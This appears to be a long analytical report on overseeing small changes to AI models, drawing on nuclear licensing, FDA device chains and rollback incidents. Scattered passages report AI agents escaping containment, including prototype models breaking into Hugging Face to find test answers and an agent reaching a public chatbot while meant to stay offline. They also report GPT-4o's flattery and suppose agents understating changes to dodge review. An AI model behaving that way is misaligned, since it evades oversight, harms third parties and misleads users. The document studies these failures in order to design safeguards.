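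Some nuclear companies are trying to automate the original version of this task, deciding whether a change needs a licence amendment under section 50.59. In *Automating 50.59s with AI*, a set of slides for Nuclearn, the software company he co-founded, Fox divides the work into three steps: determining whether section 50.59 applies to the change, screening the change, and evaluating it in full. He counts roughly 100 applicability determinations and ten screenings for every full evaluation, but the Inspector General's figures for an average reactor imply about 95 screenings per evaluation.

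Fox gave a general model, Claude Opus 4.1, a report about a missed test of a turbine valve and asked for a screening. The result looked competent, but the model used four screening questions where the industry's guidance has two, and it confused screening with the previous stage. Three of its four questions closely follow the rule's definition of a change, so the error may not have led to a wrong decision. Fox also sells the alternative to a general model, which gives him an interest in the result. Still, a busy engineer might sign a screening that looks right but follows the wrong procedure.

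Nuclearn's software instead splits an applicability determination into more than 20 steps and makes over 80 calls to language models. One agent looks up the technical specifications, another searches the safety report, and a third looks for oversights in the analysis. This copies the checks plants already use, in which an engineer reviews their own work, a colleague reviews it, and then someone independent verifies it.

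Fox considers the determination and the screening ready for use. He is more cautious about full evaluations, which can require new calculations and knowledge that only experienced staff have. He says the software is "definitely" useful for speeding up engineers' research, but only "maybe" rigorous enough technically. Nuclearn says its products are in use at more than 65 reactors worldwide, and the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists a talk by Fox on 50.59 determinations in September 2025. Fox gives no accuracy figures, so his view that the determination and the screening are ready is a vendor's opinion.

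The closest figures are for a related task. Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications*, tested language models at Idaho National Laboratory on applications to raise a reactor's power, a change that usually needs an amendment. The best models answered up to 100% of questions about the documents correctly, but they typically took eight minutes per question, and slightly rewording a question could produce a wrong answer. On 450 questions that software generated from one application and graded automatically, no model outside the frontier group scored above 60%.

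Mapes and colleagues identified several causes of error. The software sometimes retrieved the wrong document or failed to verify that the source text was accurate. A model could also rely on its training instead of the document, or invent an answer. Newer models may well do better. Still, sensitivity to wording is a serious fault in a classifier, because two engineers could describe the same pump differently and get opposite answers about whether it needs approval.

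Atomic Canyon's assistant, the industry's most widely available AI tool, has more modest functions. It answers questions with references to source documents and finds reports of similar events at other plants, and a troubleshooting function is in development. The company's August announcement that the assistant was available across the North American fleet does not mention 50.59 screening (Atomic Canyon, 2026).

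Utilities have also measured little about the AI they use. ScottMadden's *AI in Nuclear Operations* counts more than 60 deployments in the US fleet and finds no quantified operating benefit for roughly 60% of them. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* opposes such uses, arguing that generative AI makes licensing mistakes more likely. A trial comparing AI-drafted screenings with experts' decisions would do more to resolve the disagreement than further deployments. It should report changes the AI wrongly screened out separately from evaluations it called for needlessly.

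### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to send doubtful cases to a person. Vorwerck describes a version of this that an engineer at Nuro built for coding agents before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and passed anything sensitive to a person through the company's chat system. If a laboratory did the same with its small changes, reviewers would receive 34 a week and spend eight and a half hours on them.

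This works only if the classifier reports uncertainty when it should, and a model that screens a valve test with the wrong questions may report none. The Idaho result suggests that the laboratory could ask the model the same classification question in several wordings and send the change to a person whenever the answers differ. This test multiplies the computation needed and catches only errors that depend on the wording.

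A laboratory should send a proposed model change to a person after the classifier first refuses it. Auto mode involves a person only after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, the agent gets the reason for each block and looks for a safer way to do the task. This is sensible for commands, because the next attempt is often harmless, but it would be risky for model changes. If a classifier has a 17% chance of passing a bad proposal each time, and each decision is independent, the chance that it passes at least one of three resubmissions is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%.

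Sending doubtful cases to a person provides little protection if the change goes ahead while that person decides. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint.

A laboratory can also exclude some classes from self-classification, as the draft envelope does for changes to the tests or the scoring. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, because he doesn't like Claude to send them on his behalf. Engineers at Nuro prohibit the most dangerous commands. But if the proposing agent decides whether a change falls into an excluded class, the exclusion achieves very little. Software should make that decision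 wherever possible, for example by sending a person every change to the files that hold the tests and every edit to a system-prompt line that a reviewer has marked as important for safety. The drawback is that somebody will spend 15 minutes approving a spelling correction.

Scoring the proposer's classifications against later checks takes the longest to produce useful results. With 17 checks a week and a 2% error rate, even a perfect inspector would find only about one misclassified change every three weeks. By the time the laboratory had found ten, it might have replaced the agent. The old agent's record might not apply to its replacement, since OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra worse at staying within scope than the version it released in early September.

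Planted cases give an answer sooner and can show which way an agent errs. Suppose the laboratory gives an agent equal numbers of borderline proposals that belong inside and outside the envelope, all about equally difficult, and the agent gets 20 wrong. If the agent were just confused, about half the errors should go each way. If 18 of the 20 errors classified an outside change as inside, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce at least 18 errors in that direction only about once in 5,000 trials. The agent might be understating changes to avoid review, or its training might have rewarded finishing tasks too heavily. In either case, the laboratory should stop relying on its classifications.

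### When both models miss the same thing

A second model is most useful when its mistakes differ from the proposer's. If the proposer misclassifies a share *a* of changes and the second model misses a share *b* of those errors, a share *ab* of all changes gets past both. But *b* might be much higher than the second model's average miss rate, because it applies only to changes the proposer has misclassified.

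If half of the laboratory's seven weekly errors come from a blind spot the two models share, the second model will miss all of that half. If it also misses 17% of the rest, about four bad changes a week will get past both models, compared with one or two if the errors were unrelated. A third model with the same blind spot would also miss the errors that come from it.

We can't tell from Anthropic's figures how large this effect is. Its classifier and coding agents are all Claude models, so they probably share some blind spots, but the 52 actions include only overreach that somebody noticed. The proposing model and the classifier may well make the same mistake about a harmful change that looks ordinary, such as training on number sequences that pass on another model's traits. Removing the proposer's arguments doesn't help, since the classifier can reach the same wrong conclusion on its own.

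Using a classifier from a different company should reduce the overlap in the errors the two models miss. Some overlap would remain, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. The laboratory would also have to show another company's model what it is working on. The laboratory can measure the overlap by planting known errors and counting how many each model misses and how many both miss. Anthropic's tester study allowed the same measurement for people and software.

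Planted errors cover only the mistakes somebody thought of, so the laboratory also needs people to read a random sample of changes, including those that both models passed. With 17 such checks a week, the sample would include one of the four undetected errors about once every five weeks, and the person reading it would still have to recognise it.

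## Drift across many small approved changes

A model can get steadily worse even if a second model or a human checker confirms that each change belongs inside the envelope. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory tests how often its office model asks before deleting a file the user may need. The approved version asks in 95% of test cases, and the envelope lets each update score up to half a percentage point lower than the version before it. Twenty updates that each lose the full half point would lower the score to 85% without breaking the rule. If the laboratory made all 340 of its weekly small changes to this one model, working around the clock, it would make 20 in about ten hours.

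Small changes can add up to a large drift when the limit on each change is fixed, and also when the limit shrinks as the model approaches danger. For example, if each change may use 10% of the remaining safety margin and uses its full allowance, the share of the original margin left after *n* changes is 0.9^*n*, which is about 35% after 10 changes and 10% after 22. The margin never reaches zero, but a reviewer who agreed to this limit may not have meant to let 22 changes use up 90% of the margin.

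### How the nuclear rule handles accumulation

The nuclear rule's dose guide lets each change increase the dose by up to a tenth of the gap to the legal limit. Operators measure the gap from the dose in the latest analysis, so each increase raises the starting point for the next change and shrinks the increase allowed.

In a 1999 example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, dropping a fuel assembly would expose the thyroid of a person at the site boundary to 25 rem, and the legal limit is 300 rem. A change needs approval if it raises the dose by more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the limit, which here is 27.5 rem. A single change that raised the dose to 65 rem would add 40 rem and need approval. But two unrelated changes could reach 65 rem without approval if the first raised the dose to 52.5 rem and the second added 12.5 rem, because the second would be allowed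 to add up to 24.75 rem.

Minimal increases can add up only to the NRC's guideline for this accident, which is 75 rem here. The rule also does not let an operator exceed, even slightly, the design limits for the barriers that hold radioactive material in. An operator could keep emergency pumps that deliver 500 gallons a minute instead of the original 700 if analysis showed that the barriers would stay within those limits.

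Accident frequency is less tightly limited. The final draft of the industry's guidance (NEI, 2000) applies the 10% limit to the frequency just before each change, so eight 10% increases would multiply the frequency by 1.1^8, or about 2.1. The operator would need approval if an accident moved into a more frequent category, but the categories are very broad. One covers incidents expected about once in a plant's lifetime, and the next covers those expected about once a year.

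Engineers usually judge frequency without calculating it, which makes accumulation harder to see. *Plans for Final Rule* (Travers, 1999), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, conceded that nobody can distinguish a "negligible" increase from a "minimal" one without numbers. The staff had looked for a figure that would work for all accidents but found none. Ten increases, each too small to discern and so counted as minimal, could add up to a noticeable one, and the ten files would contain no figures for calculating the total.

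Operators must also evaluate unrelated changes separately. The Commission worried that an operator who combined several changes could use an improvement in one to hide a loss in another. One commenter had wanted this to be allowed, as long as the net effect reduced risk or raised it only minimally. Separate evaluation prevents such trades, but then no single evaluation covers the combined losses.

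The Commission proposed that operators report how each change affected the probability and consequences of accidents, so that its staff could track the "cumulative effect of minimal increases". Many commenters objected to the burden, and some feared having to put numbers on increases they had judged only qualitatively. The Commission dropped the proposal and relied on its specific limits and on the regular updates to each plant's safety report. The NRC's Inspector General later found that staff often read those updates very late.

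The industry has since written guidance for advanced reactors that is based on total risk, NEI's *Technology Inclusive Risk Informed Change Evaluation (TIRICE)* (2024). Under the licensing method behind it, a company estimates the risk from each accident and the combined risk from all of them, then compares the combined risk with fixed safety goals. The NRC endorsed the guidance in June 2026 as an alternative to the usual eight questions, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*. A combined figure makes drift visible if the estimates are good, but an AI laboratory has no comparable figure.

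### Why tests miss the small steps

The laboratory does have tests, but a small loss is hard to tell from chance. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2.0% of a certain kind of prompt, and an update raises the rate to 2.2%. The number of prompts needed for each version to detect the difference is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates, *n* is about 81,000. The 3,000 prompts in the draft envelope would detect the increase about 8% of the time, hardly more often than they would raise a false alarm if nothing had changed.

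The laboratory can use fewer prompts if it gives both versions the same ones and looks only at those where the results differ. If the new version failed on every prompt the old one failed on, plus a few more, about 4,000 prompts would be enough. But retraining usually fixes some failures while causing others, and then the number needed rises back towards 81,000. At 81,000 prompts per change, 340 changes a week would produce more than 27 million answers to grade.

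The increase becomes easier to detect as updates accumulate. After ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points, the rate is 4.0%, and distinguishing that from the original 2.0% takes only about 1,100 prompts per version. With 3,000 prompts per version, comparing the sixth update with the original would have roughly a five-in-six chance of detecting the increase. A laboratory that compares each version only with the one before it could run the same test on all ten updates and would probably never find convincing evidence of an increase.

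More frequent comparison also produces more false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 340 harmless changes a week would set off 17 alarms, about half of them for apparent improvements. The laboratory could set a stricter threshold, but it would then need more prompts to detect the same drift, or would detect only larger drift.

### Random drift and directed drift

How far the model drifts depends on whether the changes move it in the same direction. If all 20 updates moved the asking score half a point the same way, it would drift the full ten points. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the score by half a point, many would cancel out. The score would typically end up about 2.2 points (0.5 × √20) from where it started, and would be as likely to be higher as lower.

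Agents select changes that improve one score, and this may also move a linked score in a consistent direction, so its drift may not be random. Suppose an agent trains ten versions of each update and proposes the one that does best on spreadsheets. A model that stops to ask questions finishes fewer tasks, so the versions with high spreadsheet scores tend to ask slightly less often. Repeated selection therefore tends to make the model ask less over time, even if nobody intended that.

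If the spreadsheet and asking scores have a correlation of *r* across the ten versions, and the asking score has a standard deviation of *s*, choosing the version with the best spreadsheet score moves the asking score by about 1.54 × *r* × *s* on average. (The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.) With a weak correlation of −0.3 and a standard deviation of half a point, each update lowers the asking score by an average of 0.23 points. After 20 updates the expected loss is 4.6 points, about twice the random spread. After 100 updates the expected loss is 23 points and the random spread is only about five, because directed drift grows in proportion to the number of updates, while random drift grows with its square root.

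OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to stop early but worse at staying within its permitted scope. The two changes may be linked, although the published accounts don't establish that one caused the other.

Directed drift is also easier to recognise if someone looks at many updates together. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the asking score, the score would fall in at least 15 of 20 updates only about 2% of the time. A reviewer who saw 15 falls would have good reason to investigate, even if no single fall was significant on its own.

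### Chains of medical devices

Regulators have a much longer record of approving medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones. Under a procedure called 510(k), the FDA clears a device if the company shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device.

These chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces the ancestry of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. These are undercounts, because predicate information was missing for 128 devices in the chains.

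In principle, a chain of approvals need not lose anything, because substantial equivalence is supposed to mean that each device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. That standard is stricter than a rule that allows a half-point loss. However, according to research reviewed in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, the FDA has interpreted terms such as "intended use" loosely, and over time it has cleared heavily altered and even novel devices as equivalent to old ones. Comparing a device with its predicate also does not establish that the predicate was safe. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a predicate that has been recalled.

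The best-known failure is DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

Cardiac implants usually go through a more demanding process, in which the company submits clinical evidence for the original device and then files supplements for later changes. In *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways*, Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim (2014) counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and similar implants between 1979 and 2012, and 5,829 supplements to them, with a median of 50 per original. In a group of supplements for significant changes from 2010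 to 2012, fewer than a quarter included new patient data. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis and St. Jude's Riata, two families of defibrillator wires that the manufacturers later recalled, reached the market through supplements.

The FDA reviewed these changes individually, so the drift happened under case-by-case approval. Reviewing every proposal doesn't prevent drift if the reviewer compares each one only with the one before it.

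But the studies count successive changes without measuring how large each one was. Many supplements concerned manufacturing, and others surely made implants better. The hip might also have failed because of one bad design decision rather than dozens of small ones. The histories are good evidence that a device can become very different from anything tested in patients without a reviewer having to judge the total difference, but they are weak evidence about how often such differences cause harm.

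### Evidence from repeated training

For AI models, the evidence about single changes is much better than about long series of changes. Each of the insecure-code experiments, for instance, measured the large effect of one fine-tune, which is a different danger from many small effects adding up.

A 2025 paper by Shao, Ren and colleagues, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examines agents that keep improving themselves by retraining, storing memories of past tasks, writing their own tools or rearranging how they work. Some of these agents behaved less safely as they accumulated memories, even when the underlying model was among the strongest available. A laboratory might easily leave these memories out of its list of changes, since adding a memory hardly looks like a change to the model.

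*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, but that the measured loss varied surprisingly with trivial details of the training and testing. A laboratory that saw a half-point fall in a safety score would therefore have to ask whether repeating the same fine-tune would produce a half-point rise.

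Two results from the experiments on single fine-tunes suggest that drift in training may often be directed. The first is subliminal learning. If each version writes training data for the next, a trait that enters once could persist, and filtering the data might not remove it. Second, Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment is more stable than a narrow bad habit. Later updates would undo random drift by chance, but they might not undo general misalignment.

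Both inferences go beyond what the experiments tested. Neither the experiments nor the 2025 studies provide a figure for loss per update that the laboratory could use in its own calculations. The laboratory would have to measure that loss itself by keeping old versions and running the same sealed tests on them at intervals.

### What would have stopped the 20 updates

Several remedies would have interrupted the fall from 95% to 85%, though at very different points. The settings in the table are invented, and the scores are treated as exact.

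| Remedy | First update it stops | Loss already in use |
|---|---|---|
| All updates for one purpose share a single half-point limit | 2nd | 0.5 points |
| No version may be more than 1 point below the last one a reviewer individually approved | 3rd | 1 point |
| Losses since the last individual approval may total 3 points | 7th | 3 points |
| Approval expires after 10 updates | 11th | 5 points |
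| Approval expires after 30 days | None, if all 20 happen in ten hours | 10 points |
| A reviewer examines the week's changes together | None, but finds the loss afterwards | 10 points |

The first remedy adapts an idea from NEI's nuclear guidance, which allows operators to evaluate changes together if they depend on each other or address the same issue. If all 20 updates were meant to improve spreadsheets, the laboratory could treat them as one change from the start. But somebody has to decide which updates belong together, and an agent could avoid the limit by describing each one as a separate project. The laboratory must also add up the group's losses on each test without subtracting gains on others. Otherwise, a better spreadsheet score would offset a worse result on a test of whether the model deletes files without asking.

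Comparison with a fixed baseline needs no such judgment and should be the default. The draft envelope already limits losses to one point "from the baseline", but that wording doesn't limit the total loss across updates if every version that goes into use becomes the new baseline. The wording should name the last version that a reviewer individually approved, as the envelope's limit on the data mix does. The laboratory reuses the baseline's score in every comparison, so it can justify measuring that score once with far more than 3,000 prompts. The updates' own scores would still be uncertain by about 0.4 points either way, so the limit might take effect an update or two early or late.

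A fixed baseline can let later updates undo earlier improvements unnoticed, which the nuclear rule prevents. If the first ten updates raised the asking score from 95% to 98%, the next ones could lose four points before anyone looked. Under the nuclear rule, a plant that reduces its accident dose has to measure later increases from the lower figure, a requirement some operators complained about. A laboratory can get both protections by comparing each update with the baseline and with its predecessor, as the FDA recommends for devices with pre-approved updates.

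A budget acts later in this example, but it can cover changes that tests don't measure. The draft envelope lets each fine-tune use one hundred-thousandth of the model's original training compute. If the laboratory ran 340 fine-tunes of this size a week on one model, they would use about 18% of the original training compute in a year. A budget of one thousandth of the original training compute between individual reviews would run out after 100 of these fine-tunes, or about two days. It would stop the series even if no test score had changed, so it would sometimes stop a harmless one.

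Making approvals expire is the simplest remedy to enforce, because software only has to count updates or days. Counting updates works better when agents make them. If the laboratory made one update a week, a 30-day approval would lapse after five updates and a loss of 2.5 points. If it made one every half hour, the same approval wouldn't lapse soon enough to interrupt them. Anthropic's former six-month trigger for new tests had the same weakness, because it also counted time.

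Reviewing changes as a group comes too late to stop drift from a fast series of updates, but it is the remedy most likely to explain it. A reviewer looking at all 20 updates together could see that the asking score fell each time, that the same agent proposed them all, and that the model finished more tasks as it asked fewer questions. The reviewer could also look for changes that are harmless alone but might be harmful together, such as a shorter system prompt and a new file tool. This would take two hours a week, which fits within the laboratory's spare review time.

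Every remedy that ends in individual approval depends on which versions the reviewer compares. Suppose the fixed baseline stops the third update, at 93.5%. The reviewer decides that a loss of 1.5 points is tolerable, approves the update and makes that version the new baseline. If this happens at every third update, all 20 updates go through with six individual approvals, and the score still ends at 85%. To prevent this, the reviewer should see the original version's score at every re-approval. The laboratory should also set a floor, such as 90%, that an ordinary reviewer is not authorized to lower, much as no series of minimal increases can take a plant past its barrier limits. The floor would stop the eleventh update however many times reviewers had reset the baseline.

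## Rollback as a condition of pre-approval

The remedies for drift stop a series of updates, but by then people may already be using a worse model. The argument for making rollback a condition of pre-approval is that a wrong approval does less damage if the laboratory can quickly restore an earlier version. A reviewer can therefore accept weaker evidence for a change that the laboratory can undo.

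If none of the draft envelope's 3,000 tests produces a harmful answer, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1%. If rollback cuts the time people spend with a bad version to a tenth, the laboratory could accept a rate ten times as high for the same expected harm, and 300 clean tests would be enough. But cutting the tests to 300 would use up the whole benefit of rollback, so users would be no safer than before.

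Software companies have long planned for rollbacks. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google assumes every new release may contain bugs, because some appear only once the software is in use.

### What an earlier version restores

Restoring a model's old weights (its parameters) brings back its old behavior, provided the rest of the system is restored too. If the laboratory also changed the system prompt and added a tool, nobody has tested the old weights with the new prompt. The software engineering paper *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends rolling back the whole configuration. An agent may also have stored memories that the old version can't read. In that case, Lonkar (2026) suggests restoring a snapshot of the memory in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*. Lonkar has not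 tried the proposed framework on a real agent, but this advice follows ordinary software practice.

Rollback does not reverse what the model has already done outside the laboratory's own systems. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on AI systems that learn from memory, gives tool calls, disclosures, transactions and human decisions as examples. If the office model has emailed a client's salaries to the wrong person, restoring the old weights won't retrieve the email. Rollback also can't recover a copy of the new weights that someone has stolen.

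A trait can also survive a rollback in models that learned from the changed one. OpenAI found a harmless example when its models began mentioning goblins often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures while training ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up only 2.5% of responses but contained two thirds of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026, but that could not remove the habit from models that had already learned it. A more harmful habit, such as deleting files without asking, might spread in the same way.

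Finally, people come to rely on a model. Restoring the old version does not undo decisions they made on the new version's advice, such as leaving a job. Rollback can also cause harm, for instance if a company's payroll depends on a function that only the new version performs well.

### A formula for the harm

A simple formula separates the harm that a rollback limits from the harm it leaves:

*H* = *r* × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *I*

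Here *r* is the rate of harm while the bad version is in use, *t*₁ is the time to detect the problem, *t*₂ is the time to revert, and *I* is the irreversible harm. When the rate of harm depends mainly on how many people use the model, a convenient measure of exposure is the user-day, which is one person using the changed model for one day.

Suppose a developer releases an update to all of its 100 million users, finds a flaw after three days and takes one day to revert. The exposure is 100 million × 4, or 400 million user-days. If the developer first releases the update to 1% of users, fewer people can report the flaw, so finding it might take six days. If reverting still takes one day, the exposure is 1 million × 7, or 7 million user-days, which is about 57 times smaller.

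Engineers call such a partial release a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* says this requires a way to give the change to a subset of users, an evaluation of whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that acts on the result. New Relic's *Canary deploys best practices* says that a slower release gives better data, and that a larger group represents users better but exposes more of them to a bad change.

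The saving disappears if the developer extends the same update to everyone too early. If it does so after three days, before the flaw is discovered, and finding the flaw takes another three days of full release, the total is 403 million user-days, slightly more than if the developer had skipped the partial release.

Rare harm may not appear in a partial release. If an update seriously harms one user in ten million each day, a full release produces about ten cases a day. A six-day release to one million people has only a 45% chance of producing any, and staff might dismiss a single case as a coincidence.

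The invented laboratory would also have too few users to test each change separately. If all 340 of its weekly small changes applied to one model and each needed a week's trial with a separate 1% of users, the trials would need more than three times as many users as the model has. The laboratory would therefore have to release changes in batches. Staff could then trace a bad result to a batch but not to the change that caused it, and a rollback would remove the good changes along with the bad one. Staff would have a reason to hope the problem goes away on its own, because a rollback would lose a week's improvements.

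There is little research on how well partial releases work for AI models. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the established methods come from ordinary software, and that for models the data may shift during the comparison. If the spreadsheet model does worse in the last week of March, the update might be the cause, or people might be sending it more complicated spreadsheets at the end of the quarter.

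### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o to some users first, and still went on to release it to everyone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

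OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly report flattery, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

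OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poor evidence because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the new reward used. A model that learns to please people in the moment will tend to get good ratings from them in the moment. Giving the update to more users would not have corrected this bias.

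The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

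Detection therefore took about three days, and removal took nearly two more. OpenAI's figure of 24 hours for the rollback excludes the time between recognising the problem and starting the rollback. The quick edit on Sunday night also shows that a developer can lower *r* before the rollback is complete. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI does not estimate how many of them the update harmed, and many people who took its bad advice may not know it was bad.

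After the rollback, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and committed to explicitly approving a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. The company also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to its expert testers and sometimes offer a version to volunteers first.

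So OpenAI asked for more human judgment before release even though its rollback had worked. This was reasonable because people were using the model for deeply personal advice, and an update could influence serious decisions within days. But OpenAI had approved this update individually, knowing its experts had doubts. The case is evidence against relying on rollback alone, but it gives no reason to think individual approval is enough either.

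### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, withdrew a faulty update much faster than OpenAI did, but the damage lasted longer. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers and checks them for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two ways the company updated Falcon.

CrowdStrike tested new versions of the software extensively, using both automated and manual tests. It installed them on its own machines first, then gave them to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other class, Rapid Response Content, specified which new threats the software should look for. CrowdStrike treated these updates as configuration data, not code. An automated validator checked them, but CrowdStrike did not release them in stages or give them the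 same internal tests and reviews as software, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike had a good reason for the lighter checks, because attackers can strike while an update is still being released in stages. But it defined the class by file type, while the possible damage depended on what the software did with the file. On 19 July 2024, a file in this class crashed Windows computers.

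The fault had been there for months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of detection rule expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. In every test and earlier update, the rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. The July update was the first to require a specific value for it. CrowdStrike had released that update partly because four earlier updates of this type had caused no trouble, but none of the four had required the software to read the 21st input.

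CrowdStrike reverted the file after 78 minutes. TechTarget's *Microsoft* reports Microsoft's count that it had by then affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many computers could recover on their own, but some crashed before they could download the corrected file, as Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* warned its users. Someone had to go to each of those machines, which heise online's *CrowdStrike outages* gives as the main reason the update was so damaging. If one in ten affected machines needed a 15-minute visit, the visits took more than 200,000 hours. The number of Windows computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

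The total of *t*₁ and *t*₂ was therefore 78 minutes on CrowdStrike's servers and ten days or more on some customers' machines. The rollback failed on the worst-affected machines because it relied on what the update had broken. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if the agents that run its release system used the model they were supposed to withdraw.

CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing this class of update in stages, gave customers more control over when they received it, and planned to test rollback as well as installation. For AI models, the closest equivalent to Rapid Response Content is probably the system prompt, because an edit to it can also look too minor for a full release process.

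### Harm before a release

Withdrawing a release can't prevent harm that happens before the release. According to OpenAI (2026), the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI was testing several models' ability to find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. No member of the public was using the prototype, so its exposure in user-days was zero.

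After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. This was about as complete a withdrawal as a developer can make, but it did not undo the damage. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace passwords and other credentials, and work out what the agents had seen. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. The agents had also copied some private evaluation data to a public page.

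Detection was slow as well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the main break-in began around 11 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Staff connected the alert to the disclosed break-in the next day. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings. In the formula, *t*₁ should therefore end when someone with the authority to stop the run understands the problem, not when a colleague first notices something odd.

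OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company improved that monitoring by studying this incident, so the estimate is probably too favourable for the next one. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Safe behaviour in a product may therefore be poor evidence that the same weights will behave safely in a research environment.

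OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during training, in May. A laboratory that lets agents train freely and reviews only releases, as the nuclear precedent on installing equipment might suggest, therefore has to decide whether the training run, as well as the release, can be reversed. In its later guidelines on training runs, OpenAI accordingly asks for containment and live monitoring.

### Three tests of reversibility

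A reviewer should count a change as reversible only if the laboratory has rehearsed the rollback, knows how long it takes to detect a problem and can limit the effects outside its own systems.

A rehearsal means restoring the old version under normal load and timing how long that takes. According to Lonkar, the laboratory would need to keep the earlier configuration, the versions of its tools, the settings that direct users to one version or another, and instructions for restoring any stored memory. The rehearsal should include a case in which the new version has failed completely, which CrowdStrike's rollback couldn't handle. Somebody also needs the authority to start a rollback without a meeting. The conditions for starting one should be written down beforehand, and *MMLA* treats a stop condition as invalid if someone relaxes it after a bad result without recording a new protocol.

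Detection time is harder to establish because it varies with the kind of harm. A laboratory might notice within minutes that a model has stopped answering, but never notice that it has become slightly more flattering. It can measure some of these times by giving its own staff a version with a known, harmless fault and recording when the person in charge hears about it. If no test or complaint would reveal a particular harm, the laboratory should treat *t*₁ for that harm as unlimited.

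A reviewer who has both times can write a limit on exposure into the envelope. Suppose the office model has one million users, the limit is 100,000 user-days and a rollback takes a day. A release to 1% of users stays within the limit if the laboratory finds the problem within nine days. A full release would exceed the limit in under two and a half hours, before a rollback could finish, so pre-approval could not cover a release to everyone at once.

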